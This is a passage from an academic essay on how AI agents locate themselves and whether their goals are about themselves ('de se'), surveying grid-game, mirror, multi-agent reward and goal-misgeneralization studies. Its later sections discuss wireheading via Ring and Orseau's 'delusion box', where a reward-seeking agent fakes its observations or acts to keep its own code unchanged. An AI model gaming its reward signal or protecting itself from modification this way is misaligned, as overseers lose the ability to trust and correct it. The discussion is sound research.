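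The self-tag here is a sentence in the model's reasoning, which the researchers copied into the conversation, so it was part of the model's input on later turns. By step 17 the model was writing "We are at (12,4)" and planning from that position. The link between DARKBLUE and the buttons came from one press and the memory of where things had been. It can't have come from being rewarded for moving DARKBLUE, because none of the model's weights changed during the game.

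That was an easy case, settled by a single press, and it is a single run. The overall scores are harder to interpret, because a player also has to learn what each object does and how to win, and finding oneself is only a small part of this. Across all the games, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65 per cent of the levels it was tested on, people solved 75 per cent, and double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, solved 28 per cent. In the *Zelda* game, people needed a median of 62 steps to win a level for the first time and double DQN needed 23,940. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell to 18 per cent when its written reasoning was turned off, but we can't tell how much of the loss came from failing to find itself.

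An agent with an egocentric view can appear in its own observations if there is a mirror in the room. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input, control a simulated body from a first-person view. The model couldn't see the body's colour directly. The room contained several coloured cubes and an unlabelled mirror, and the task was to go to the cube that matched the body.

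Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90 per cent of runs and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71 per cent. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view at some point in every run but was right in only 57 per cent, and Ministral 3 14B was right in fewer than 10 per cent. The weaker models often took the reflection for another agent, so finding the mirror wasn't their main difficulty. In Molyneux and Teller's terms, they had a file on the figure in the mirror but didn't link it to the file for the agent whose body they moved.

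A model's statements about itself were a poor guide to what it had seen. In 62 per cent of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for its own body before the mirror came into view. It usually reached the right cube anyway, so it must have corrected many of these guesses.

A model could also pass this test without comparing its movements with the reflection's, because if only one body is in sight, it is reasonable to assume that the body is the model's own. Ziliotto and colleagues therefore designed a harder version with one to six other agents in the room, some of which might have the same colour. This version is closer to the self-finding games, because the model has to work out which reflection moves when it moves, as Perry might have done in the supermarket by raising an arm.

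### Learning what the buttons move

Engineers had used the connection between actions and movements well before these tests, mostly to speed up learning. Psychologists call an infant's understanding of what it controls *contingency awareness*. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave Atari agents something similar by training a second network to infer from two successive screens which button the agent had pressed between them.

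In *Freeway*, for example, the agent moves a chicken while cars drive past. The cars move the same way whatever the agent does, so only the chicken's movement gives a clue to which button the agent pressed. A network trained to predict the button will do best if it relies on the chicken's movement, even without labels that identify the chicken as important.

The network divides the screen into a grid of 9 × 9 cells. For each cell (i, j), it computes a set of scores e(i, j), one for each possible button, based on how the cell looks and how it has changed. It also gives the cell an attention weight α(i, j). The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The predicted probabilities of the buttons are then

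softmax( Σ α(i, j) · e(i, j) ),

where the sum runs over all 81 cells and softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. The training data need no labels, because the agent's own record shows which button it pressed. The cell with the highest α is the network's estimate of where the agent's figure is. In the four games where the researchers checked this against the console's memory, the estimate was typically one or two cells off. The error rose when the agent entered a new room in *Montezuma's Revenge* and then quickly fell.

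The agent earns a bonus of 1/√n for reaching a situation for the nth time, where a situation consists of the figure's estimated cell, the type of room and the points earned so far. It gets 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. The bonus matters most in games where points are rare, since an agent that presses buttons at random may never score and so have nothing to learn from.

| Game | Without the bonus | With the bonus | With the true location |
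|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 7.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 13 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| *Private Eye* | 574 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 204 | 1,100 |

These scores are for a learning algorithm called A2C. With another algorithm, PPO, and more training, the bonus raised the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 29 to 11,618. The estimated location was as useful as the true one from the console's memory in the first two games, but much less useful in the other two.

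The attention weights, α, are a version of b spread over 81 cells, but they fall short of a self-tag because the network computes them from the current screen alone. The action and the change on the screen affect α only during training, when the network learns from them what sort of shape to look for. After that, it picks out the chicken by its appearance. Choi and colleagues thus automated the discovery of a fixed link. If a programmer made the buttons control one of the cars instead, α would stay on the chicken until further training moved it. With two identical chickens, the network would have little basis for choosing between them.

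The policy gets recent screens as input and doesn't receive the estimated location either. The location affects only the bonus, which is part of the reward, so a trained agent could play without the second network.

In *Ego-Foresight*, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) reverse the direction of prediction with a system that uses actions to predict what the camera will show. They tested it on simulated robot arms and walking bodies that are visible in the image.

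1. An encoder turns a few recent frames into a list of numbers, which the designers divide into a large "scene" part and a small "agent" part.
2. A second network takes the agent part and the planned actions and predicts what the agent part will be several steps later. The scene part stays as it was.
3. A decoder combines the two parts into a predicted picture, and training reduces the squared difference between this picture and the real one.

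The agent part is too small to hold everything that moves, so training fills it with whatever can best be predicted from the planned actions, which is usually the robot's own body. The robot can also make some random movements at the start of training, as babies do, because purposeful movements alone don't show it enough of what its body can do.

Adding this to DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from images, improved results on 21 of 26 tasks and worsened none. Adding it to TD-MPC2, which also learns a model of its surroundings, improved results on 8 of 10 tasks. Overall, the extended DrQ-v2 also did better than SEAR, a method that gets a ready-made outline of the robot from the simulator. A larger agent part made learning worse, possibly because it could then include things other than the robot.

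When the robot picked up a hammer, the system predicted the hammer's movement along with the arm's. When the robot pulled open a door, the predicted image left the door mostly in place. The researchers explain that the arm fully determines how a held hammer moves, while the door's movement has no such consistent relation to the robot's. The "agent" therefore includes whatever moves predictably with the robot's actions, even if it isn't part of the body. SEAR's outline can't expand in this way. The system's gains over other methods were larger on tasks with tools.

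The agent part represents the robot's body, so it is a self-representation in a modest sense. It is also more flexible than a link to one shape, since it includes a hammer while the robot holds it. It is less clear whether the agent part amounts to a self-tag, because the designers decide in advance which numbers belong to it, and the robot never has to work out which of several bodies is its own in these tasks. A shadow that always followed the arm would presumably count as part of the agent too.

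### Reading a position from a trained network

Neither of these methods shows what an agent learns about itself without a special training goal. Researchers can look for this with probes, which are small classifiers fitted to a network's activity, like those Labash and colleagues used. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find a staircase in a room of 15 × 15 squares from the game *NetHack*, then trained probes to predict each agent's row and column.

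In the first experiment, the agent received the whole map and a close-up of the 9 × 9 squares around it. In a room with hidden teleportation traps, the probes were right at most 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. The map showed the agent's position, so a low score doesn't mean that a network lacks the information. The probes were very simple, and the network may have held the position in a form they couldn't use.

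The later experiments removed the map and gave the agent only the close-up, first 5 × 5 and then 3 × 3 squares. Its network had a memory. The researchers also left out positions from which a wall was visible, so the agent could estimate its position only by combining what it saw with what it had seen and done before, for example by tracking its steps since it last saw a wall. With the 5 × 5 view, the probes were right 25 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the room and the type of probe, against 9 per cent for guessing. With the 3 × 3 view, they were right 28 to 60 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing.

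Immertreu and colleagues conclude that the agents had developed a world model, but they are more cautious about a self model and say that future work must separate the two. They have good reason to be cautious. Suppose a probe finds the number 4 in the activity of an agent four squares from the west wall. The number could mean "I am in column 4", which mentions the agent, or "the wall is four squares to the west", which doesn't, and the probe can't distinguish between them. The second is just a remembered version of the docking policy's distance reading.

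A probe also can't show that the agent uses the information. The researchers propose to check this by changing the encoded position, but that would test for a position, not a tag. A network might store the positions of three monsters in the same way as its own, and a probe could find all four. Whoever trains the probe knows which position is the agent's because they chose the probe's target.

Finding a self-tag would require an agent that had learned to play as different figures in different runs. The coin game suggests that the agent's activity should contain something like b that depends on which figure the buttons move, not on where that figure is. If a researcher changed this value from red to blue, the agent should start steering by blue's position while its information about both positions stayed the same.

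### A label from the designer

When several agents share one network, designers often supply the tag themselves by adding an *agent index* to the input, so that the policy becomes π(a | o, i). Without the index, four robots that run one policy on the same overhead map all get the same output, as robots A and B did, even if they need to go in different directions. Robot 2 might therefore receive the map with the numbers (0, 1, 0, 0), and robot 3 the same map with (0, 0, 1, 0).

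These four numbers are the weights b from the coin game, extended to four candidates. During training, each robot earns rewards for what its own wheels do, so the network learns to steer by the second entry on the map when it receives (0, 1, 0, 0). The index can also help robots whose egocentric sensors let them steer without it. If two robots meet at a doorway and each sees the other straight ahead, a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way will send both forward or make both wait. With an index, the policy can learn to let robot 1 through first.

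The index passes the test for a self-tag, because changing it changes which robot's position the network steers by. It refers to the same robot whichever instance of the network receives it, so it works like a name and not like "I". It labels the receiving robot only because the designer sent it to the right machine. If she gives robot 2's index to robot 3, robot 3 will drive according to robot 2's position. With its weights frozen, the network will keep doing this unless it has already learned to compare its commands with what moves on the map.

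## Does implicit self-reference give an agent de se goals?

An agent index determines whose position a network uses to steer, but not which goal the steering serves. Suppose a policy turns its robot left because the coin is on the robot's left. Its goal might be "that I get the coin". But a policy with the goal "that the coin is collected" would also turn left, because it controls only its own robot. "On my left" describes how to reach the coin, which is the same for both goals.

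A *de se* goal doesn't require egocentric input either. The coin-game agent with a self-tag gets a picture that any onlooker could use, but it earns points when its own square reaches the coin. If the agent has a goal, "that I reach the coin" describes that goal well. So egocentric control isn't necessary for a *de se* goal, but it might still be sufficient.

### Two ways to depend on a centre

One argument that the agent has *de se* goals is that its policy's success condition, S(π), is a set of centred worlds. If success always depends on who is at the centre, the goal seems to be about that individual.

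But success can depend on a centre in two ways. Let out(w, c) be the world that results from running π in the body at c, starting in world w. An agent-neutral goal is a set of worlds, P, and gives

S(π) = {(w, c) : out(w, c) is in P}.

A *de se* goal is a set of centred worlds, G, and gives

S(π) = {(w, c) : (out(w, c), c) is in G}.

Under either goal, c determines which body acts, but only the *de se* goal depends on c again at the end, when we check whether the right individual has the coin. Suppose C is behind glass again, and only one robot is switched on at a time. Even if the goal is "that the coin is collected", S(π) contains (w, A) but not (w, C). S(π) is a set of centred worlds for both kinds of goal, so we can't infer a *de se* goal from it.

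Egocentric input is evidence against *de re* goals. If A and B face each other with the coin halfway between them, they receive the same observation, as the two robots at the doorway did. The goal "that robot A gets the coin" requires A to advance and B to stay put. Without an index or a visible difference between the robots, the policy can achieve this only by luck.

### Two robots and one coin

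To compare the remaining goals, suppose that two instances of one policy drive robots A and B, and that the coin disappears when a robot touches it. Each instance knows where the coin and both robots are. Driving uses a little battery, so neither robot moves without a reason. Both instances have the same goal, and the table shows the predicted behavior of the instance that starts in A under each possible goal.

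| Goal | B is nearer to the coin | The instance moves to B's body | Its camera shows a false picture of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that I get it" | It races B | It tries to get the coin with B | It goes after the real coin |
| "that robot A gets it" | It drives to the coin, and B lets it through | It keeps B out of A's way | It goes after the real coin |
| "that it is collected" | It leaves the coin to B | It uses B if B is nearer | It makes sure that one of them gets the real coin |
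| "that I receive the reward signal" | It races B only if the signal requires A to get the coin | It does whatever triggers the signal on its own input | It keeps the picture if the picture triggers the signal |

In the second case, an engineer connects the instance to all of B's sensors and motors, so the wires aren't crossed. In the table, "I" is assumed to stay with the running instance, not with the robot it leaves behind. In the last case, the instance knows the picture is false. If it believed the picture, the robot would stop under all four goals.

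A real policy might learn to drive towards any coin it sees. It would race for the coin even when B is nearer, and if it were put in B's body, it would drive B to the coin. This behaviour fits the goal "that I get it", but it is weak evidence for that goal if the policy has no input for other robots, because then it couldn't give way to B whatever its goal was. A policy that can detect B and can wait would provide better evidence.

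Suppose a programmer adds an input, the other robot's distance to the coin, and the rule "wait if the other robot is nearer". Every input is still a distance or direction that the robot measures from its own body. The policy now leaves the coin to B, as we would expect if its goal were "that it is collected". The same egocentric sensors are therefore compatible with either goal.

### What a goal ascription rests on

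Every policy is by definition a rule that turns inputs into outputs, so that alone can't be a reason to deny that either policy has a goal. It makes more sense to ask when we can predict a policy's behaviour better by attributing a goal to it than by describing its rule.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this question into a formula, following earlier work on "agents and devices". Let τ be a record of what a system did. One hypothesis is that the system is an agent that pursues some reward function R, and the other is that it is a device that follows some fixed rule d:

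p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

The weights η are the prior plausibilities of each reward function and each rule. The system counts as goal-directed if p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average. The docking policy might well fail this test, since two short formulas describe it. A robot that found its way to the charger around many unfamiliar obstacles would probably pass. The result depends on η, however, which someone has to choose.

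Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. The mouse's run fits all these goals, which differ by adding or dropping conditions. The goals "that the coin is collected" and "that the coin is collected by me" also differ by one condition.

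They also put two mice in the maze. The game is cooperative if both mice benefit whenever either finds the cheese, and competitive if each benefits only by getting there first. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, neither the other mouse nor a researcher watching them can tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Any account of one mouse's goal therefore depends on assumptions about the other.

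This is a good reason to distrust a goal ascription based on how a robot behaves alone in a room. The choice between goals still isn't arbitrary, because the rows of the table predict different actions, which an experimenter can check. There will always be some pairs of goals that no test has yet separated, but the same is true of rival hypotheses about most other things.

One way to look for an agent's goal is to inspect its network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This was a hard test, since very different weights can compute the same function. The networks also sorted data points rather than acting in an environment. For both reasons, we can infer little from the result about what a probe might find in the activity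 of a running policy.

They report a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and they take it to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. If so, a policy's lack of a self-representation isn't a reason to deny that it has a *de se* goal. Just as Perry's coffee drinker doesn't need to represent himself to reach for his coffee, a policy might pursue the goal "that I get the coin" even if no part of it represents "I" or getting the coin.

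### Which actions get the credit?

If behaviour in a single-robot room fits several goals, perhaps the training does more to settle which one a policy has. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, adjust a network's weights, θ, to increase its average reward, V(θ). Let τ now be the record of one episode and R(τ) the total reward in it. Then

V(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) · R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. To find out how V changes with the weights, we take the gradient, ∇, and use the fact that ∇p = p · ∇log p:

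∇V(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ).

The probability of an episode is a product. Some factors come from the environment, such as the chance that a wheel slips, and the others are the policy's probabilities for the actions it took. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't contain θ. This leaves

∇V(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ],

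where the sum now runs over the steps of the episode. After each episode, the algorithm therefore changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α · R(τ) · Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ),

where α is a small step size. The term ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in weight space that makes action aₜ more likely after history hₜ. A high reward makes all the actions of that episode more likely in similar situations. In practice, programmers subtract a typical reward from R(τ) and call the difference the *advantage*, so that an episode that went worse than usual makes its actions less likely.

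No term in this update refers to a goal. The reward is a number that multiplies the changes, and credit goes to the actions in the same record as the reward. With several instances, a programmer has to decide which instance's reward goes with which instance's actions.

Suppose robots A and B run the same policy. Each has a button that subtracts 1 point from its own score and adds 3 to the other's. They choose simultaneously and independently whether to press, and the policy presses with probability p.

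| A | B | A's reward | B's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| helps | doesn't | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| doesn't | helps | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| doesn't | doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under individual reward, the algorithm credits A's actions with A's reward alone. Whatever B does, A gets 1 point less if it helps. Under shared reward, the algorithm credits A's actions with the sum, which is 2 points higher if A helps. If a single weight θ sets the probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the average push on θ from A's choice is

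individual: −1 · p(1 − p),  shared: +2 · p(1 − p).

B's choice contributes the same push. Starting from p = ½, the combined push is −½ under individual reward, which makes helping rarer as training proceeds, and +1 under shared reward, which makes it more common.

With individual reward, the algorithm lowers the shared weight θ, even though raising it would increase both robots' average reward, which is −p + 3p = 2p each. This happens because the algorithm credits A's reward only to A's actions and treats B's actions as part of A's environment. If it also credited A's reward to B's actions, the expected gradient from A's reward would be (−1 + 3) · p(1 − p), which is positive.

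This result also depends on the choices being independent. If the instances received the same observation and used the same random numbers, they would always choose alike. Helping would then always coincide with a reward of 2 and not helping with 0, so individual reward would favour helping. For a correlation ρ between the choices, the push from A's choice is (3ρ − 1) · p(1 − p), so helping becomes more common when ρ exceeds ⅓.

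When each instance is rewarded individually and chooses independently, training selects behaviour that fits the goal "that I get the reward", even towards a perfect copy. If the reward is shared, training selects behaviour that fits a goal the instances have in common. The network and its egocentric inputs could be the same in both cases.

### Copies that compete and copies that share

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison with the language model Qwen 2.5 7B playing against itself. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total,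 they get coins in proportion to their requests.

The best arrangement is for the player with the losing hand to leave all ten coins to the winner. Over many rounds the hands even out, so each player averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5.

The copies averaged 27.5 with individual reward and 49.9 with summed reward. With individual reward, they told each other truthfully which hands they held and then asked for everything. Identical weights didn't stop them from competing, as the calculation with the buttons predicts.

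Games between copies of a model still don't settle why the copies cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when every player is the same model, an agent that responds to the stakes may produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule. The study therefore also had models play with scripted partners and with other models.

Piche and colleagues similarly paired a cooperative model, trained on summed reward, with a greedy one, trained on individual reward. The cooperative model averaged 17.5 points and the greedy one 50.6, for a total of 68.1, compared with 55 for two greedy players. An agent whose goal is a high total should leave coins to a greedy partner who values them more. The result fits an agent-neutral goal, but it also fits a habit of asking for little when holding a losing hand.

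Cooperation can also serve a *de se* goal. Another training method, Advantage Alignment, produced agents that mostly cooperate with agents trained the same way (41.6 points each) but stop cooperating when a partner is greedy (26.2 points to the partner's 30.0). In a game with many rounds, an agent that cared only about its own points would have good reason to behave this way.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019, shows how egocentric input can serve a team. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, five copies of one network controlled the five heroes of a team. Their inputs were nearly identical, apart from an input for which hero the copy controlled and some features such as "vector to me" and "is this unit attacking me?". The researchers blended individual and shared reward with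 a setting they called team spirit, τ (a number here, not an episode):

rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄,

where ρᵢ is the reward that hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. In a team of two, pressing the help button changes the helper's blended reward by

(1 − τ) · (−1) + τ · (−1 + 3)/2 = 2τ − 1,

so training favours helping when τ is above ½. In a team of five, the 2 points of net benefit are spread over more heroes, and τ has to be above about 0.71.

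Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted full team spirit, because only the team can win. But at the start of training, agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest, and agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The researchers think individual rewards give a clearer signal while a hero is still learning to move and fight. So a designer might use individual rewards for a while without wanting selfish agents.

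Even full team spirit wouldn't make the goal agent-neutral. In 80 per cent of training games the current network played both sides, and each hero's reward was reduced by the enemies' average. All ten heroes in those games ran the same weights, but five played for one team's victory and five for the other's. This fits the goal "that *we* win", which corresponds to the set of centred worlds in which the centre's team wins. That goal is still *de se*, although it is always met for all teammates or for none.

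*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses shared reward on a larger scale. It trains a language model to run as an organisation of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, which all share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions and context. Every part of every agent's output gets the same advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0 per cent as an organisation of nine and 23.8 per cent alone. But in separate tests of collective action, cooperation didn't improve uniformly and varied with the incentives and enforcement in each situation. Shared reward on team tasks evidently doesn't guarantee a general concern for others.

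Sometimes a shared policy can't achieve even the goals its designers reward. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) reports on tasks in which each agent has to move towards a particular colour. Agents with separate networks learned this easily, while agents that shared one policy and couldn't perceive their own colours learned only a poor compromise. An agent index helped but didn't fully solve the problem. An egocentric view shows where each colour is relative to the agent, but not which colour is the agent's own target.

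### The coin at the end of the level

When there is only one robot in the room, individual and shared reward are equal in every episode, so they produce the same updates. Training therefore can't favour the goal "that I get the coin" over "that the coin is collected". Reinforcement-learning researchers have seen a similar problem in CoinRun, a platform game.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents got 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour fitted "move right", which in training had always taken the agents towards the coin.

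Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to make an agent pursue them anywhere.

An agent can also appear to have the intended goal by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the original way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall for ever with the coin in view behind it.

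A robot trained alone is in the same position with respect to *de se* and agent-neutral goals. When it first meets another robot near a coin, its behaviour will depend on which pattern its network learned, however the designer described the reward. The CoinRun results suggest addressing this by including some training episodes where another robot is nearer to the coin and the two kinds of reward differ. It is unclear whether a small share of such episodes would be enough, since recognising another agent's interests may be harder to learn than recognising a coin.

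### A picture of success

The goal "that I receive the reward signal" raises another issue, because it can come true while the coin stays where it is. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study it with a thought experiment. Their agents plan ahead to maximise a utility u(h), where h is the agent's own history of actions and observations. Each agent has access to a *delusion box*, a device between the world and its sensors. If the world sends observation o′, the agent receives

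o = d(o′),

and the agent may choose the function d. It can leave observations as they are, or replace them with anything it likes.

For a reward-seeking agent, the reward is part of the observation, so it can set d to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is worth at least P · 1. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, even if everything goes perfectly in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

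P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If it expects to earn half the maximum reward by honest work, it switches once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a different goal may do the same. If its utility depends on whether its observations show that it has reached the goal, it can have the box produce those observations. An agent that tries to predict its observations can have the box produce predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of the environment avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the environment from fake observations.

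A goal about one's own history is always *de se*, because the history belongs to one agent, but a *de se* goal can also be about the world. The goal "that I get the coin" is an example, since an agent can fail to get the coin while its history looks like a success. Similarly, Lewis's amnesiac wants to get out of the library, and a convincing dream of the street wouldn't satisfy him. So even if we knew that a policy's goal was *de se*, we wouldn't yet know whether it was about the agent's situation or its inputs.

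Training by reward doesn't by itself make an agent seek the reward signal. Ring and Orseau's agents calculate future utility before they act, whereas an ordinary policy doesn't, nor does it receive the reward as an input. But the training update reinforces whatever actions preceded a high reward. If a robot happened to block its camera during training and the scoring program mistook this for success, the robot would become more likely to do it again.

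*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes to avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's model of its environment, not over its observations. An agent that models the box correctly would predict that a fake picture doesn't move the coin. This requires an accurate model, as the paper acknowledges, but a bad model causes trouble for an agent whatever its goals are. For the goal "that I get the coin", the model also has to include the agent and mark it as the one that should end up with the coin.

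Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. They argue that in a simple version of this case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code unchanged, because it can use the box only while its code survives. Their formula checks the code only where the agent runs. An identical copy on another computer would not count, so this too is a *de se* goal.

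### Whose kind is "our kind"?

People have many *de se* goals, and this could cause trouble for a system that learns its goals from them. Phil Goetz has made an argument of this kind about inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people value from what they do. A system that watches people will notice that they care a great deal about human suffering. It could interpret this in three ways:

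- *De re*: people care about humans, that particular species.
- *De dicto*: people care about whatever fits some description, and humans happen to fit it.
- *De se*: people care about *us*, meaning their own kind.

Goetz finds the *de re* reading implausible, because it would be a strange coincidence for humans to have picked out their own species from all the species on Earth. The *de dicto* reading also depends on some luck, since humans would have to fit the description for nearly everything people care about. The *de se* reading involves no coincidence, and he thinks evolutionary theory requires this reading. But a system that adopted human values in this form would care about AI systems.

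The argument moves from what people value to what the system will value, which is a separate question. Let G be the set of centred worlds (w, c) in which c's kind does well, and suppose a system correctly infers that G is Alice's goal. It can then evaluate G with Alice at the centre, which gives the ordinary proposition that humans do well, or with itself at the centre, which gives the proposition that AI systems do well. Goetz's reasons for thinking that G describes Alice's goal don't determine which centre the system will use.

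The design of the system matters more. If engineers build a program to infer Alice's goals and act on her behalf, its goals refer to Alice from the start. A robot that copies people's movements from first-person video is more likely to substitute itself for Alice. If the video shows a hand bringing food towards the camera, the robot may learn to bring food towards its own camera instead of to Alice. Goetz's worry is therefore reasonable for imitation with egocentric input, but weaker for systems that represent whose goal they are serving.

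The appeal to evolution is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection, like training, acts on behaviour. Among our ancestors, a disposition to care for creatures with human faces and voices would have had nearly the same effects as a disposition to care for one's own kind. If selection produced the first disposition, it would explain why humans care about humans, but the content of their concern wouldn't be *de se*. Neither disposition explains every case, because people also look after dogs and give money to protect whales.

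"Our kind" could mean one's family, one's country or everyone who can hold a conversation. A system that learned from human writing might include its readers in its kind. The *de se* reading leads to concern for AI systems alone only if the system takes "our kind" to mean just AI systems.

A reader commenting on the online essay *a case for ai alignment being difficult* objects more generally that any serious artificial general intelligence would have to understand that different agents have different indexical needs, which hardly any humans find difficult. The author replies that a system may know this and still not care. Both points seem right. A system can understand that Alice wants Alice to eat, but whether it acts on this depends on what training or design has made it pursue.

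*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) gives a working example of moving the centre. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same predictor to what happens to other agents, whose rewards it can't observe. An agent that has learned that apples are rewarding can recognise when another agent gets one. Each agent has to keep rehearsing its memories of rewards, because an agent that spends all its time cleaning the river stops eating apples and would otherwise forget that they are rewarding.

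This method works because all the agents like apples. A robot that needs charging would wrongly conclude that Alice does too if it applied its own reward predictor to her. To serve her, it would have to learn what is good for her from evidence about her. Examples in which people look after only other people would fit all three of Goetz's readings, just as levels with the coin at the wall fit two goals. Examples in which people care for animals, or in which a machine serves people even though this leaves it somewhat worse off, would help to distinguish the readings.

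## What happens when the agent models itself as one object in the world?

The docking policy only reacts to its inputs. An agent can also plan by trying out sequences of actions in a world model, an internal model of its surroundings and how they change, and then carrying out the sequence with the best predicted result.

For the docking policy, the wiring determined which body, c, carried out action a in w′ = f(w, c, a). A planner has to work out the next state for itself:

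ŵ′ = f̂(ŵ, ĉ, a).

Here ŵ is the model's version of the world, and f̂ is its version of the rule for how the world changes. If ŵ is a map with two robots on it, "go forward" has no definite result until the program specifies ĉ, the robot that goes forward.

Suppose robot A is at (2, 1) and robot B is at (4, 3), both facing north, and the charger is at (4, 4). With ĉ set to A, the best plan is to go forward three times, turn right and go forward twice. With ĉ set to B, going forward once is enough. If A's planner has ĉ set to B by mistake, it outputs "go forward", and A ends up at (2, 2) instead of at the charger. The value of ĉ is a self-tag, like the weights b in the coin game, and this planner needs one.

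Some world models don't need a self-tag. A model can predict the next egocentric observation from the current one. For example, if the charger is three squares ahead and the robot goes forward, the charger will be two squares ahead. This model doesn't represent the robot, so there is nothing to tag. A model needs a self-tag when other things react to the agent's body. To predict whether B will stop at a doorway, A's model has to include A, because B stops for whatever is in its way.

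### From the map to the motors

Perry's 1986 paper distinguishes levels of belief that help explain how a map can guide action. *Primary* beliefs, like the Z-landers' beliefs about rain, are at the lowest level. They guide action directly and have no part that stands for the place. Indexical beliefs, such as "it is raining here", are at a higher level and do have such a part. *Identificatory* beliefs, such as "this place is Palo Alto", connect indexical beliefs with what a person knows about places by name.

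Suppose a visitor reads in a newspaper that it will rain in Palo Alto this afternoon. She has a reason to take an umbrella only if she also believes that this place is Palo Alto. She can then infer that it will rain here and act as a Z-lander would.

A planning robot needs the same kind of link. Suppose robot B adds a puddle at (2, 2) to a map it shares with robot A. A needs the equivalent of "this position is (2, 1), facing north" to convert that entry into "puddle one square ahead". Its wheels can then respond to the puddle's relative position, as the wheels did under the docking policy. A can also use the link in reverse to add what its camera detects to the map for B.

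So the implicit arrangement remains at the lowest level, where the motors respond to distances and bearings. The planner adds a step that can go wrong. If A places itself at (3, 1), it will expect the puddle to be on its left and go forward. It will stay dry only if it really is at (3, 1). If it is at (2, 1), it will drive into the water.

Agents without wheels can lack the link too. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, imagines an AI system that knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates, but doesn't know that it is such a system and so may send none. DeepSeek V3.2 did form this kind of belief about itself in the grid game, when it pressed a button and concluded that it was the dark blue figure.

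### A robot that needs an "I"

In *So You Think You Exist?* (2006), the philosophers Jenann Ismael and John Pollock argue that anyone who built a robot with roughly human abilities would have to give it something like the word "I". They compare "I" to the red dot on a map, which connects the map to the world because it marks a position on the map and also picks out a place in the world by being there. Adding more detail to the map would not make that connection for a lost visitor.

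Their argument takes the designer's point of view:

1. The robot has goals in which it plays a special part, such as getting its own batteries charged.
2. No description is sure to pick the robot out, because its designer can't predict all the environments it will work in.
3. To achieve any goal, the robot has to learn what it can do and what happens when it does it. It learns this mainly from what it has done before, so it must be able to distinguish its own actions from other events.
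4. The robot's perception, goals, memory and control of action therefore need a shared symbol for the robot that isn't a description.

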